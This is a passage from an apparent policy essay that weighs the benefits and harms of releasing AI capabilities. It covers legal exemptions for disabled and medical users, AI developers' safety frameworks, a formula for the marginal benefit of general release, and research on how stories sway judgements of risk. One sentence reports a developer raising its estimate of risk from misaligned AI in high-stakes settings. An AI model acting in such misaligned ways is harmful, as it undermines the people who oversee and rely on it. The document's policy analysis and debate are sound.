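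Those cases are a problem for vetted access, because the users were scientists and some might have had respectable employers. Checking that an applicant works at a real institute would not show what the institute intends, so a developer also has to monitor vetted users. Anthropic keeps Mythos users' data for 30 days by default for this purpose. Many drug companies will dislike that because their unpublished designs are very valuable. Anthropic is building a system that stores the data on the customer's own infrastructure.

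Vetted access strengthens the case for caution about general release. If an antibody team can get access to the model by applying, a public block delays treatment for its patients only by the weeks that the application takes, whereas a block with no exceptions could delay it by years. The companies' case for withholding these abilities from the public therefore depends on how quickly and fairly they admit honest researchers, and they have published almost nothing about either.

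## Medical and assistive exemptions in law

Anthropic and OpenAI decide in private which biologists may use their strongest models. Lawmakers and regulators have to publish the wording of an exemption, so anyone can check whom it covers, who settles doubtful cases, what proof people need and when it expires. Several American and European laws that affect AI make exceptions for medical or assistive uses. Some of these exceptions meet disabled people's needs poorly, and the one that meets them best is not in force.

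### A robocall rule that catches disabled callers

The Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991 bans most calls to American mobile phones and home lines that use an "artificial or prerecorded voice" without the recipient's prior consent. In February 2024, a few weeks after the fake Biden calls in New Hampshire, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates American telephone networks, ruled unanimously that AI-generated voices count as artificial. Callers can still use AI voices if they follow the rules for other artificial voices, which usually means getting consent. The law firm Wiley pointed out in *FCC Extends Regulatory Reach Over AI* (2024) that the FCC (2024) had oversimplified when it announced in its press release that it had made AI voices in robocalls illegal.

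The ruling applies even when a live person controls the voice, according to Inside Global Tech's *FCC Confirms TCPA Artificial or Prerecorded Voice Restrictions Apply to AI Technologies* (2024). This is because some call centres use soundboards, on which an agent clicks to play recorded phrases, and the FCC had already ruled that the law covers these calls despite the agent's presence. But Alexis Bogan, the patient in OpenAI's preview, also controls an artificial voice when she types into her app, so on a literal reading she would need a plumber's consent before using it to call his mobile. The TCPA lets people sue for at least $500 for each unlawful call.

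There seem to be no reports of anyone suing a disabled caller over this, and few people would want to. The risk of a lawsuit may matter more to companies deciding whether to build such apps. In August 2024 the FCC proposed an exemption so that its rules would not deter people from developing or using them.

The FCC's *Implications of Artificial Intelligence Technologies on Protecting Consumers From Unwanted Robocalls* (2024) proposes an exemption for people with speech or hearing disabilities. They could make calls in an artificial voice without getting consent or giving the identification that robocalls require. The exemption would cover voices produced by AI or any other technology designed to help them use the telephone, but not calls that contain advertising. The FCC also asked whether to include people with other disabilities.

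Callers would not have to prove they were disabled. The FCC thought a proof requirement could burden them and invade their privacy, and it had no grounds so far to expect abuse. It also decided against limiting the number of calls. The TRACED Act, a 2019 law against robocalls, requires every exemption to specify who may call, whom they may call and how often, but the FCC tentatively concluded that the ban on advertising would limit the number of calls well enough. A fixed limit could cut disabled people off from the telephone and would force them to count their calls.

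The FCC's proposed exemption for disabled callers is well designed. It places almost no burden on the people it serves and gives little help to fraudsters, who already break the law when they imitate someone's grandson to get money. The best protection against mass calling is that the disabled person takes part in each call, but the FCC mentions this only to explain why it needs no limit on the number of calls. A final rule should make this participation an explicit condition. Otherwise, an organisation might claim the exemption for thousands of automated calls made in one disabled employee's name.

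The proposal also has legal difficulties. Congress allows exemptions for calls to mobile phones only if the person called does not pay for the call, and the FCC has interpreted this to mean that an exemption does not cover calls that count against that person's allotted minutes. A disabled caller can't know what plan a stranger has. The FCC asked whether it could relax this interpretation or have telephone companies ensure that nobody pays for these calls.

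The FCC also suggested an alternative: defining "artificial voice" to exclude assistive technology. Consumer groups that campaign against robocalls favoured this approach in the National Consumer Law Center's *Reply Comments in Implications of Artificial Intelligence Technologies* (2024). The narrower definition would avoid the problem of who pays. But the FCC would have to reconcile it with its earlier rulings on live callers, and it worried that telemarketers would exploit the change.

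The FCC also proposed requiring callers who use an AI voice to say so at the start of each call, and asked whether to exempt some of them. Many people would probably hang up on a disabled caller who had to begin this way. The FCC also asked whether software that detects and blocks AI-generated calls might block disabled people's calls by mistake, which would make an exemption from the consent rule of little use to them.

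More than two years later, the exemption is still a proposal. The FCC's *Unified Agenda of Federal Regulatory and Deregulatory Actions* (2026), published in August, lists it under long-term actions. The last recorded step is the end of the comment period in October 2024, and the next action is "undetermined".

On 31 August 2026 the Club for Growth, a conservative group, asked the FCC to let political callers use artificial voices, including AI voices, on calls to mobiles without the recipients' consent. The FCC invited comments four days later in *Consumer and Governmental Affairs Bureau Seeks Comment on Petition for Expedited Waiver* (2026). According to Swenson's *FCC considers allowing more political robocalls before midterms* (2026), the group argued that the change would help campaigns reach voters in more languages and make polls more accurate. Tim Harper of the Center for Democracy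 and Technology told Swenson that it would create "a huge opportunity for abuse" just before an election. The request was still pending on 20 October, according to The Dispute Index's *Political AI robocalls without consent* (2026), and there is no sign of a ruling since.

In September the FCC also published a draft order, *Rules and Regulations Implementing the Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991* (2026), that would loosen the conditions on banks' automated fraud alerts. Banks have had an exemption for these alerts since 2015.

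The FCC is under less pressure to finish the exemption for disabled callers than it was to answer the banks and the Club for Growth. Banks have lawyers who follow FCC proceedings, and the Club for Growth wanted an answer before an election. Disabled callers who already make calls without trouble may not know that they need an exemption. None of this shows that the FCC is hostile to them. It moved quickly for them too in 2024, and its leadership has changed since then.

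### Emotion recognition in the EU

The EU's AI Act bans AI systems that infer people's emotions at work or in education, except those intended "for medical or safety reasons". The European Commission's original 2021 proposal did not include this ban (Global Workplace Law and Policy, *The Prohibition of AI Emotion Recognition Technologies in the Workplace*, 2025). The act's preamble cites the imbalance of power between employers and workers or schools and pupils, and doubts about whether such systems work reliably across cultures and individuals.

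According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under EU AI Act*, the ban applies only when someone sells, introduces or uses an AI system that infers emotions in a workplace or educational institution, and the system falls outside the medical and safety exception.

Some helpful tools don't need the exception because they don't infer emotions. Pain and fatigue don't count as emotions, so an airline can check whether its pilots are tired, according to CMS's *EU Commission issues guidelines on prohibited AI practices part II*. The ban also doesn't apply to a system that notes that someone is smiling, but it does apply if the system concludes that the person is happy, as Biometric Update's *EU issues guidelines clarifying banned AI uses* explains.

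That distinction suits blind users. A blind teacher could use an app that described a pupil's smile, much as Be My AI describes faces, and decide for herself what the smile meant. If the app told her that the pupil was happy, its maker would have to argue that helping a disabled user was a medical reason. The argument is reasonable, but the exception mentions only medicine and safety, and a blind person at work usually needs an aid rather than treatment.

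The Commission published guidelines on the act's bans in February 2025. eucrim's *Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices* describes the exceptions as narrowly defined. For a therapeutic use, the Commission expects a medical device with a CE mark, the label for products that meet EU requirements. An employer can't use the exception to monitor staff for stress, or even to detect burnout or depression. "Safety" means protecting life and health, so it doesn't cover detecting theft by a shop's staff.

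Detecting burnout is the most sympathetic use that the Commission rules out. An employer might want to find exhausted workers and help them, and some illness will probably go unnoticed because of the ban. But workers can't easily refuse, and what the employer learns could hurt their chances of promotion. Workers who want help can see a doctor, who doesn't decide their pay. The Commission was right to exclude this use, at least until someone shows that the systems work and that workers can safely decline them.

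Companies decide for themselves whether their systems qualify for the exception, without having to apply. A national authority can later disagree and impose a fine of up to €35 million or 7 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Freshfields, a law firm, notes that the bans require case-by-case assessment and apply both to companies that develop a system and to those that use it. A hospital therefore can't rely entirely on the seller's description. Checking for the CE mark is more reliable. The exception has no end date, but the act requires the Commission to review every year whether the list of bans needs changing.

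### Medical exceptions for intimate images

The US TAKE IT DOWN Act of 2025 makes it a crime to publish intimate images of identifiable people without their consent, including realistic ones made with AI. It exempts people who share an image reasonably and in good faith for medical education, diagnosis or treatment, or for another legitimate medical, scientific or educational purpose. This exemption protects, for example, a doctor who sends a colleague a photo of a patient's injury.

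Under the medical exception, the doctor judges whether the purpose is legitimate without needing advance certification, and a prosecutor and a court can review that judgement. This works because the exception covers a particular act by a particular person, whose reasons a court can examine. A company cannot use the exception to justify selling an app that digitally undresses anyone in a photo, even if a medical school could find a use for the app.

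The act separately requires online platforms to remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request from the person shown, or from someone acting for them. Congress included the medical exceptions in the criminal offence but not in this duty. The effect on medicine is probably small, because doctors rarely need to post identifiable intimate pictures on a public platform, and a patient who never agreed to the posting has good reason to want the picture removed.

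### Health care and face recognition in Illinois

The Illinois biometric privacy act, which led Be My Eyes to withhold face descriptions in the state, has a broad exclusion for health care. The exclusion covers information "captured from a patient in a health care setting" and information collected, used or stored for health-care treatment, payment or operations under federal health privacy law. In 2023 the Illinois Supreme Court ruled that the exclusion could also cover nurses' fingerprints, which hospitals used to control access to medicine cabinets.

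The exclusion can cover much less obvious cases. In 2023 a federal court dismissed a lawsuit against Christian Dior, whose website scanned shoppers' faces so they could try on sunglasses virtually. Sunglasses protect the eyes and count as medical devices, so the court treated the shoppers as patients in a health-care setting.

The exclusion does not cover a blind woman who wants her glasses to recognise her brother in a café. He isn't a patient, the café isn't a health-care setting, and nobody is treating her blindness. The exclusion depends on why the person in front of the camera is being scanned, not on who is wearing it, and the act has no separate exception for disability. Its definition of a private entity includes individuals, so she might have to comply with the act herself.

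She might still be able to use face recognition lawfully. Her brother can sign a written release, which he can do electronically. The harder problem is everyone else in the café, whose faces the software would also scan. Two court decisions help with that:

- In 2022 an Illinois appeals court ruled that Apple did not possess or collect the fingerprints and face data that customers used to unlock their devices, because the data stayed on those devices under the customers' control.
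- In 2024 a federal appeals court ruled against a man who had never used Facebook but whose friends had uploaded photos of him. Facebook had turned his face into numbers to look for a match among its users. The court held that the act did not cover these numbers because they could not identify him.

Glasses that matched faces on the wearer's phone, recognised only people who had signed a release and immediately deleted everyone else's data would therefore have a decent defence. It could still fail, because Apple's customers had scanned themselves and Illinois courts don't have to follow a federal court's interpretation of state law. The act allows damages of $1,000 for a negligent violation and $5,000 for a reckless or intentional one, so a cautious company may still switch the feature off in Illinois. A short clause exempting assistive devices that meet those same design limits would help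 blind residents more than an exclusion written for hospitals.

### Replicas of the dead in California and New York

California and New York have passed laws on digital replicas of the dead, mainly to protect performers and their estates. California's law, in force since 2025, requires consent before anyone uses a replica of a dead person's voice or likeness in a film, recording or similar work. It applies for 70 years after the death, and a violation costs at least $10,000. New York's 2020 law protects people who lived in the state when they died, for 40 years after death, and its rules on replicas apply specifically to performers. The state strengthened its consent requirements in December 2025.

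Neither state makes an exception for mourning. California's exceptions cover uses such as news, satire, scholarship and documentaries. Most mourners there don't need an exception, because California protects only people whose name, voice or likeness had commercial value when they died or gained it because of their death. A retired bus driver's voice usually has no commercial value, and a chatbot that imitates only his writing style doesn't use his voice or likeness. His daughter can therefore simulate him without asking anyone, and the law would do little for her brother if he found the simulation disgraceful.

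These laws treat the relatives of famous dead people as owners. In California, the rights pass to the family unless the dead person left them to someone else, and consent must come from people who together hold more than half. A widow with children holds exactly half, so she needs the agreement of at least one child's branch. This rule would settle some of the disputes over consent that companies now leave to families. But the legislature designed it to divide income, and a widow who wants to hear her husband's voice in private is in a very different position from a studio that wants to cast him.

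Under California's law, families like those who objected to Sora's videos can sue, which gives them a stronger position than a company's promise to listen does. The law doesn't protect ordinary families from a stranger who animates a dead relative's photo, or mourners from a company that puts advertisements into a simulation of the dead.

### An exemption that expires every three years

Some of the digital locks that publishers put on e-books stop a blind reader's software from reading the text aloud. In the United States, the Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998 bans breaking such locks, even for a use that doesn't infringe copyright. But every three years the Librarian of Congress can exempt particular kinds of work if the ban is hurting lawful users or is likely to do so in the next three years.

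| Law | Favoured use | Who decides | Proof needed in advance | End date |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FCC proposal, not in force | Calls by people with speech or hearing disabilities | The caller, then the FCC or a court | None | None proposed |
| EU AI Act | Emotion recognition for medical or safety reasons | The company, then national authorities | CE mark for therapeutic uses | None |
| TAKE IT DOWN Act | Sharing intimate images for medical care, teaching or research | The person sharing, then prosecutors and courts | None | None |
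| Illinois biometric privacy act | Collecting biometric data from patients or for health care | The company, then the courts | None | None |
| US copyright law | Unlocking e-books for people with print disabilities | The Librarian of Congress | Evidence from petitioners, but none from each reader | Three years |

The procedure is slow and adversarial. Supporters petition for an exemption and submit evidence and legal arguments, opponents respond, and the Copyright Office may hold hearings. The Register of Copyrights, who heads the office, consults a government agency that advises on telecommunications and then makes a recommendation to the Librarian. They have to consider how available the works are, how the ban affects teaching and research, and whether breaking the locks would reduce the works' market value.

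Blind readers have had an exemption since 2003, but it was hard to use at first because a reader could unlock a book only if every e-book edition blocked read-aloud software, and she had to check them all. The current version covers any e-book she has lawfully acquired, as long as the publisher receives the normal price.

For years, disability groups had to make their case again in each round, even though the exemption had been granted before. In 2010 the Register recommended refusing it because supporters had not submitted enough evidence. The Librarian granted it anyway, but the groups could have lost it even though blind people still needed it. The American Foundation for the Blind and the American Council of the Blind have relied on a university law clinic for help with later petitions, which a smaller charity might not have found.

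The Copyright Office introduced a shorter renewal process for the 2018 round. Supporters now file a brief declaration that the need continues, and the office recommends renewal unless someone presents meaningful evidence against it. This keeps the main advantage of an end date, a regular chance to correct an exemption that causes harm or no longer fits the technology, but puts most of the burden on those who want to end the exemption. In 2017 the office recommended that Congress make the exemption for assistive reading technology permanent, but Congress doesn't appear to have done so. The current exemption runs until October 2027.

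A successful petition only makes it legal to unlock a book. Congress separately banned the sale and distribution of tools for breaking the locks, and the Librarian can't lift that ban. A blind reader may therefore unlock her own e-book, but nobody may sell her a program to do it. Readers who can't write their own program depend on organisations that may lawfully unlock books for them, such as libraries for the blind.

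## How well the benefits are weighed

The Librarian of Congress lets blind readers bypass the digital locks on e-books only after someone has shown that the locks harm them. Companies that cite benefits to a particular group when they release or demonstrate an AI capability seldom have to provide comparable evidence.

| Case | Need shown | Size of the served group | Evidence of benefit | Narrower alternative | Who got access |
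| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI's voice copying | Speaking in one's own voice after illness | Millions with impaired speech, but far fewer who can type and have an old recording | One patient's first weeks of daily use | Access through hospitals | A few partners, later approved businesses |
| ElevenLabs' voice cloning | The same | The company's target is one million | About 7,000 people supported, some individual accounts | Voice banking, or cloning with a live check and manual review for people who can't speak | Anyone who pays, and patients free through charities |
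| Be My AI | Knowing what people in a photo look like | 500,000 blind and low-vision users of the app in 2023 | 25,000 descriptions a day, interviews | Describing people without naming them | Blind testers, later anyone with the app |
| Meta's NameTag | Knowing which friends are in the room | No published count | Interviews with eight people | Recognising only people who have agreed | Nobody so far |
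| Simulations of the dead | Talking again to someone who has died | Nearly everyone at some point | Three interview studies with 52 people in all | Recordings made in life, or an ordinary companion chatbot | Anyone, often through a general assistant |
| Anthropic's and OpenAI's strongest biology models | Treatments for diseases that have none | 300 million people with rare diseases | Laboratory results | Vetted access for laboratories | Vetted organisations |

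No one appears to have published the marginal benefit of any of these products or compared any of them with its best narrower alternative. Most of the evidence shows that people used a product or liked it, which suggests some benefit, since people rarely keep using a tool that does nothing for them.

The largest groups also have the least direct evidence of benefit. Anyone can look up how many people have rare diseases, but it is very hard to say how many of them a particular model will help.

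### What the safety frameworks require

Large AI developers publish frameworks for deciding when a model is too dangerous to release. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers "severe harm", which OpenAI defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic losses. It sets thresholds for a model's abilities in biology and chemistry, hacking, and self-improvement. When a model crosses one, an internal Safety Advisory Group judges whether the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk, and OpenAI's leadership makes the final decision.

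The group considers how capable the model is, how well the safeguards work and what other developers have already released. It doesn't have to estimate how many people the model would help, or by how much. Benefits count only indirectly, because OpenAI wants the group's recommendations to be "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible" and the group can propose other conditions for a release. Vetting users is one of the safeguards it can accept, so it could reject a general release and suggest access for hospitals instead.

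It makes sense to keep benefits out of such a decision, because a sales team can always produce a large estimate of them, and a fixed limit on risk spares the safety staff from having to argue against a story about a patient. But somebody still has to choose the limit, and setting it above zero means assuming some benefit, since a model with no benefits would not justify any risk. OpenAI's framework does not specify how large that benefit is.

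In August 2026 OpenAI announced that it could not rule out "critical" hacking abilities in Astra, a model it was preparing. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) applies the same framework, which requires the company to halt further development of a model with a critical ability until it has specified adequate safeguards. That rule applies regardless of how many people Astra might help.

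In May 2026, OpenAI published a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to meet legal requirements in California and the EU. Its bar for severe harm is much lower than the older framework's and includes a single incident with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses. OpenAI decides whether to accept the remaining risk by considering the scale and probability of harm, and the document includes no explicit test of benefit. OpenAI (2026) said the older framework remains the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks.

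The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025) has a similar structure. Companies that sign it promise to define acceptable levels of systemic risk and to proceed only if a model stays within them, but they don't have to measure the model's benefits. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (September 2025 version) requires a safety case, an argument that the remaining risk is acceptable, before the release of a model with dangerous abilities. It doesn't require an estimate of benefits either.

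Of the three developers, only Anthropic explicitly promises to compare risks with benefits. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) requires the company to publish a Risk Report every three to six months and to explain in it whether, and why, it believes the benefits justify the risks. If Anthropic finds that the industry as a whole is imposing a high risk, and defends its own conduct partly by pointing to rivals, it must add a separate analysis of benefits. The policy contains no method for measuring benefits.

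In its first report under this policy, from February 2026, Anthropic listed, for example, activities that it could carry out because it was a leading AI company, including safety research, advice to policymakers, discounts of 70 to 75 percent for nonprofits, and software connecting Claude to scientific literature that more than 10,000 active scientists used in 28 days. Anthropic concluded that its development and deployment of AI passed "a societal cost-benefit test".

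The one real strength of Anthropic's approach is that it tried to count only benefits the rest of the industry wouldn't provide anyway. But its list of benefits is a better argument for the company's existence than for any particular release. It couldn't help anyone decide whether biologists should get a model through vetting or through a public app. The figure of 10,000 scientists is a count of users, and doesn't show what they achieved or what they would have used instead.

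The report is somewhat more rigorous about harms than about benefits. Anthropic says it sometimes roughly estimates expected damage, meaning the probability of each harm multiplied by its size, but it offers nothing similar for benefits. It explains that current risks are low, so the argument about benefits doesn't yet have to justify much risk. It expected to say more if the risks grew.

Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that by August Anthropic had raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned AI in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". Anthropic still judged that its models' benefits outweighed their risks, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026).

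Outsiders have examined parts of the argument about risk. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* points out that one of Anthropic's conclusions in February rested mainly on a survey of 16 of its own staff. The benefits section doesn't appear to have had a comparable review. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* welcomes the reports as a gain in transparency but notes that they still rely largely on self-reporting. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, can request an outside review. It had not done so for the August report, according to the blogger thezvi in *Anthropic Risk Report*.

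These frameworks also cover only one of the main cases, the models of biology. A scam call, a stalker with camera glasses or an upsetting simulation of a dead parent falls far below a threshold of thousands of deaths. OpenAI's second framework lists election interference, which might include mass robocalls in a cloned voice, among the risks of "harmful manipulation", but OpenAI expects to deal with such risks mostly by monitoring after release. Companies have other policies for lesser harms and may weigh benefits carefully in private, but none of these documents commits them to publicly weighing the benefits of voice cloning, face recognition or simulations of the dead.

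### Benefits in research papers

Researchers often decide whether to publish a model's weights, and in 2020 NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, required those submitting papers to discuss the good and bad effects their work might have on society. *Unpacking the Expressed Consequences of AI Research in Broader Impact Statements* (Nanayakkara, Hullman and Diakopoulos, 2021) analysed a sample of these statements. They differed in how specific they were, how much uncertainty they expressed and whether they stressed good or bad consequences. Researchers could meet the requirement in a few sentences without measuring anything. In 2021 the conference replaced the compulsory statement with a checklist.

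Many papers still include a passage on beneficial uses. AudioCALM, a model from Alibaba and the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology, generates speech, sound effects and music, and can copy a voice from a three-second sample. The *AudioCALM* paper (Liu, Luo and colleagues, 2026) lists accessibility first among the model's positive uses, with "text-to-speech for assistive devices" as the example. It gives no number of users and doesn't describe any test with disabled people. Its listening tests used about 120 people who reported normal hearing, which is a sensible way to judge audio quality but provides little evidence about assistive devices.

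The example also doesn't require cloning, the riskiest function, because a stock voice would usually be enough. Liu and colleagues plan to release the weights under a research licence that forbids cloning people without consent. A company that makes assistive devices probably couldn't use the weights in a product under that licence, but a fraudster could ignore it. The researchers acknowledge that licence clauses alone won't stop a determined adversary.

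None of this suggests that they mentioned accessibility cynically. Few readers would expect a paper about a new way of generating audio to include a study of disabled users. But it would be a problem if someone later cited the sentence as evidence that publishing the weights helps disabled people.

### What a general release adds

A better assessment would compare a general release with the best restricted form of access. Let B stand for the total benefit of an option and H for its total harm, in the same units and over the same period. A general release is then worth B_general − H_general, and restricted access is worth B_restricted − H_restricted. Subtracting the second from the first gives the gain from choosing the general release:

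(B_general − B_restricted) − (H_general − H_restricted)

The first bracket is the marginal benefit and the second is the added harm. General release is better if the marginal benefit exceeds the added harm. People who get the tool through restricted access are not counted in the first bracket because they benefit either way.

Suppose that 100,000 people need a voice tool and that a year's use is worth $1,000 to each of them. Offering it only through clinics would reach 80,000 of them, and a few impostors who got access would cause $5 million of harm a year. A general release would reach all 100,000 but lead to $55 million of harm a year.

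General release brings $100 million in benefits and $55 million in harm, so it is better than keeping the tool from everyone. Compared with restricted access, though, it helps only the 20,000 people whom the clinics miss. They gain $20 million a year, while other people lose an additional $50 million, so restricted access is better by $30 million a year. A company could truthfully announce that the benefits of general release were nearly twice the harm, but that would leave out the comparison with restricted access.

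Benefits to ordinary users count too. If five million podcasters, gamers and office workers each gained $10 a year, that would add $50 million, and the general release would come out ahead. If they each gained less than $6, it would still come out behind. A company may well have a sound argument of this kind, but it would have to justify the $10 estimate, and the argument would depend on the gains to ordinary users. The patients' benefit is $20 million regardless of how much those users gain.

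The result also depends on how many people the restricted scheme reaches and on what rivals already offer.

| Version of the example | Added benefit per year | Added harm per year | Better choice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Clinics reach 80,000 of 100,000 people | $20 million | $50 million | Restricted access |
| The same, with five million ordinary users who gain $10 each | $70 million | $50 million | General release |
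| Clinics reach only 10,000, no ordinary users counted | $90 million | $50 million | General release |
| A free rival cuts the original benefit and harm by 80 percent | $4 million | $10 million | Restricted access, by a little |
| A free rival suits fraudsters much better than patients | $18 million | $10 million | General release |

Without ordinary users, the choice changes when the clinics reach fewer than 50,000 people, so a scheme's actual reach is very important. Real schemes can fall well short of their promises. ElevenLabs, for example, had supported less than 1 percent of its target by March 2026. A general release may also fall short. If patients miss out because nobody has told them about the tool or helped them set it up, opening it to the public might bring the total to only 30,000. With clinics reaching 10,000, the added benefit would then be $20 million again, and the company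 would do better to pay for more help.

If the clinic scheme took a year to set up, an immediate general release would help all 100,000 people during that year. The general release would be ahead by $15 million after two years but behind by the same amount after three, because its extra harm continues after the clinics open. A company could in principle open the model for a year and then restrict it, but only if it hosted the model and hadn't published the weights. Even then, people who had come to rely on it would object.

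If each of the 80,000 clinic patients had to wait only six weeks for approval, their combined one-time loss would be about $9 million, which wouldn't change the decision. The example assumes that every week has the same value, but real patients may value some weeks more than others. For someone with a fast-moving disease, six weeks can be a large part of the time they have left to speak.

A freely available rival may mean that a release adds little harm, as companies often argue, but it also reduces the benefit of the release, since patients can use the rival too. If it reduces both by the same proportion, the better choice stays the same but matters less. The rival's availability favours a release only if the rival serves wrongdoers better than it serves people in need, which can happen if it is good enough for a scam call but not for daily use. A rival can also serve people in need better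 than wrongdoers, for instance if it is easy to use but checks consent properly.

OpenAI takes rivals' releases into account when it weighs risk, but it has no rule for reducing the benefit it claims when a rival already offers it. If another developer releases a dangerous model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may relax its own, as long as it doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk, publicly acknowledges the change and stays more protective than the rival.

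Comparing each release only with what rivals offer also lets the total harm grow, because ten companies can each add a little and justify it by citing the other nine. Anthropic describes the wider situation as a collective action problem and promises to say when its models pose a significant risk in absolute terms, even if they add little to what others have already done. That promise helps readers see the total risk but doesn't stop it from rising.

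One limit of the formula is that it adds a patient's gain to a grandparent's loss as if they were the same person. Someone who thinks it worse to expose strangers to fraud than to leave a need unmet could give harm more weight, and should say how much. The inputs may also be very uncertain, especially for models of biology, in which case reporting a range of results is more honest than reporting a single figure. Still, the formula shows which numbers are missing, and most companies could at least estimate how many people a restricted scheme would leave out.

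### Stories, statistics and judgements of risk

Psychologists have tested whether a single victim moves people more than a large number of victims does. In *Sympathy and Callousness* (2007), Small, Loewenstein and Slovic let people donate to a charity part of the $5 they had just earned. In one experiment, people who read about Rokia, a seven-year-old girl in Mali, gave $2.38 on average. Those who read statistics about hunger affecting millions of Africans gave $1.14. People who got both gave $1.43, so adding the statistics seems to have reduced donations. Researchers call the stronger response to one known person the identifiable-victim effect.

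Later work suggests the effect is much weaker. Lee and Feeley combined 41 results in *The Identifiable Victim Effect* (2016) and found an average correlation of 0.05, which explains about a quarter of 1 percent of the variation in people's responses. The effect was clearer in some conditions, such as when people saw a photograph of a single child living in poverty.

Maier, Wong and Feldman repeated two of the 2007 experiments in *Revisiting and Rethinking the Identifiable Victim Effect* (2023). They found no effect, estimating that it explained a 0.000 share of the variation, with an upper bound of 0.003. Their participants made hypothetical donations, whereas those in the original experiments gave real money, so the replication doesn't settle whether the effect exists. But the claim that one patient's face overwhelms people's judgement relies on an effect that may be tiny or absent in most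 settings.

Maier and colleagues suggest that people may simply be insensitive to the number of victims. If so, this is at least as relevant to release decisions. A reader might respond in much the same way to a programme for 7,000 patients as to one for a million, and a company could leave the number out with little effect on that response.

There is stronger evidence that praise of a technology's benefits makes it seem safer. In *The Affect Heuristic in Judgments of Risks and Benefits* (2000), Finucane, Alhakami and colleagues gave people information about the risks or the benefits of technologies such as nuclear power. People who read that the benefits were high tended to judge the risks as lower, although they had learned nothing new about the risks. The researchers suggest that people judge both risks and benefits from a general feeling about the technology.

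Efendić, Chandrashekar and colleagues largely confirmed this in two larger studies, *Risky Therefore Not Beneficial* (2022). They put the original correlation between changes in judged risk and judged benefit at −0.74, with a wide uncertainty range of −0.92 to −0.30. A correlation of −1 would mean that one always falls as the other rises. Their own studies also found a strong negative relationship, except that telling people a technology had few benefits didn't make them think it riskier.

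A film about a patient who got her voice back through voice cloning could make viewers less worried about fraud, even though her recovery is not evidence about that risk. If anything, a tool that copies voices better is more useful to both patients and criminals, so the real benefit and risk may rise together.

A recent experiment came close to testing this with synthetic speech. Erscoi and Kinnunen (2026), in *I Hear, Therefore I Trust*, asked 47 people to mark the parts of 20 recordings that sounded fake. Some participants read that they were evaluating a groundbreaking technology, and others that a malicious group was attacking users. Which description they read had no overall effect on how well they spotted fakes, though people who got the favourable one spent about 22 seconds longer on each recording. The study was small, and it measured whether people could hear a fake, not how dangerous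 they thought fakes were. Erscoi and Kinnunen write that beneficial uses have made deepfakes seem less serious to the public, but they cite earlier work for this and didn't test it.

None of these experiments involved a company's board. A board has weeks to decide, staff who can look up the numbers and a financial interest in the answer, so it may be less swayed by a story than a volunteer with five dollars to donate, or it may use the story to justify what it already wanted. Members of a group can also correct or reinforce each other's mistakes. OpenAI scaled back its voice release in the same month that it publicized Bogan's case, so there is little sign that the case kept its leaders from seeing the risk. The experiments are more relevant to how readers, voters and customers respond to such stories, though they measured donations and opinions about other subjects.

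Sympathy can also work against a release. The grandparent in the scam call is an identifiable victim, and so is a woman whose stalker might use camera glasses. If vivid examples of individual people distort judgement, they could do so in either direction.

### People who go without

Withholding a capability can also harm people, but this harm is easier to miss. Someone who loses money to a cloned voice may file a complaint, and a journalist can report it. A patient who never learns that she could have had her old voice back won't know to complain. People also blame companies for scams that their products make possible, but rarely for failing to help patients, so a cautious executive has a reason to withhold too much.

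Be My AI's users were unusual because they had received face descriptions before losing them, so they knew what was missing and could protest. A biologist whose question triggers a safeguard at least knows the model refused, but the patients who might have benefited from an answer will never hear of the refusal.

OpenAI's definition of severe harm illustrates the imbalance. A weapon that kills several thousand people would meet it. If blocking a model delayed a treatment and several thousand patients died as a result, the framework wouldn't count their deaths as a harm of blocking it. A fair assessment has to include those patients, even when nobody can identify them.

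A release decision should count the harm of withholding only once. The first bracket of the formula already includes it, as the benefit that people would get from a general release but don't get from restricted access. A company that lists "20,000 patients helped" as a benefit of release and "20,000 patients harmed" as a cost of restriction has counted the same people twice. The patients whom a clinic already serves don't belong in either figure.

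The size of that bracket depends on how much patients benefit from restricted access. Unpublished exceptions, long waits and rejected applications reduce that benefit. OpenAI could count how many people fail its spoken consent check because of a speech impairment, and Anthropic could publish its figures on applications from biologists. Applicants who gave up partway through the form would be harder to count, but a short survey of clinics and laboratories would find some of them.

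## Ways to serve the need without a general release

Patients gain little from restricted access if they can't pass its checks, so the design of those checks largely determines whether a company can argue that only a general release would meet their needs.

*Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022) points out that a model is both a file people can copy and a tool they can use. A developer that keeps the model on its own servers can let people use the tool without giving them the file. Publishing only part of the file works badly. Microsoft researchers once released a chatbot called DialoGPT without the code that produces its text, because its output was often offensive. The release was useless to people who couldn't replace the missing code, and it gave the full chatbot to anyone who found a substitute online.

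Shevlane separates limits on use from limits on changing or copying a model. Limits on use can be built into the software or into the procedure for getting access. A developer that doesn't want its language model to diagnose patients can remove medical text from the training data, or it can deny access to users who want the model for diagnosis. Procedures matter most for voice cloning, because a patient's request looks the same as a fraudster's.

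*Asymmetry by Design* (2025), a report on AI and cybersecurity, recommends that developers decide whom to help as well as whom to keep out, a policy it calls differential access. Developers would promote access to low-risk abilities, for instance by publishing the model or subsidising its use. They would sort users into tiers for medium-risk abilities, and deny access to the highest-risk ones by default, except to a few people who defend computer systems. According to the report, developers often consider only how people could misuse an ability, without asking whether defenders could use it safely.

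The report's method of choosing defenders doesn't suit patients. It ranks organisations by how securely they can handle a tool and how much others depend on them, so the maker of an operating system comes ahead of a small firm. A woman who has lost her voice would rank low on both measures, because she may have only a phone passcode for security and nobody depends on her for protection. But the principle that access should go to the people with the best claim, however strict the scheme, applies to her too.

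### What each design checks and how it fails

| Design | What the check covers | Who checks | Example |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
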